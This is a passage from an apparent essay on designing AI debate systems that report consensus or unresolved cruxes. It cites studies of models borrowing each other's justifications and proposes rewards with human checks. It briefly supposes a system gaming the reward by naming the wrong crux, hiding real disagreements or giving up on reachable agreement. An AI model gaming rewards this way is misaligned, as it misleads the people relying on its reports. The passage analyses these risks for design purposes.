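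The overlap in the values that models cited rose by 30% to 60% in discussions that ended in consensus, and by 6% to 17% in those that did not. A model that changes its verdict has to justify the new one, and it may borrow the justification the other model just gave, so the larger rise doesn't necessarily show moral convergence. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, on models that are now old, and current models may behave differently. A developer would need to test how current models reach agreement before treating it as evidence about a moral question.

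In the facts-first design, people from both groups should therefore rate any statement on values, even if the debaters agree on it. The system also needs a reward for reporting disagreement. Suppose it gets 0.5 for reporting an unresolved crux. If its best specific statement would win approval of 0.55, it will offer the statement, but if that statement would win only 0.40, it will report the crux. If the reward for reporting a crux is too high, the system will give up on agreements it could have reached, and a reward that is too low will encourage it to hide real disagreements.

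The system could also earn this reward by naming the wrong crux. Jiang and colleagues offer little evidence on how accurately models identify cruxes they cannot resolve, because only 12 of their sessions ended with the consultants still divided. A developer could check by asking people on each side whether they would change their answer if they changed their mind about the reported claim. If most say no, their disagreement depends on something else, and the system should not receive the reward.
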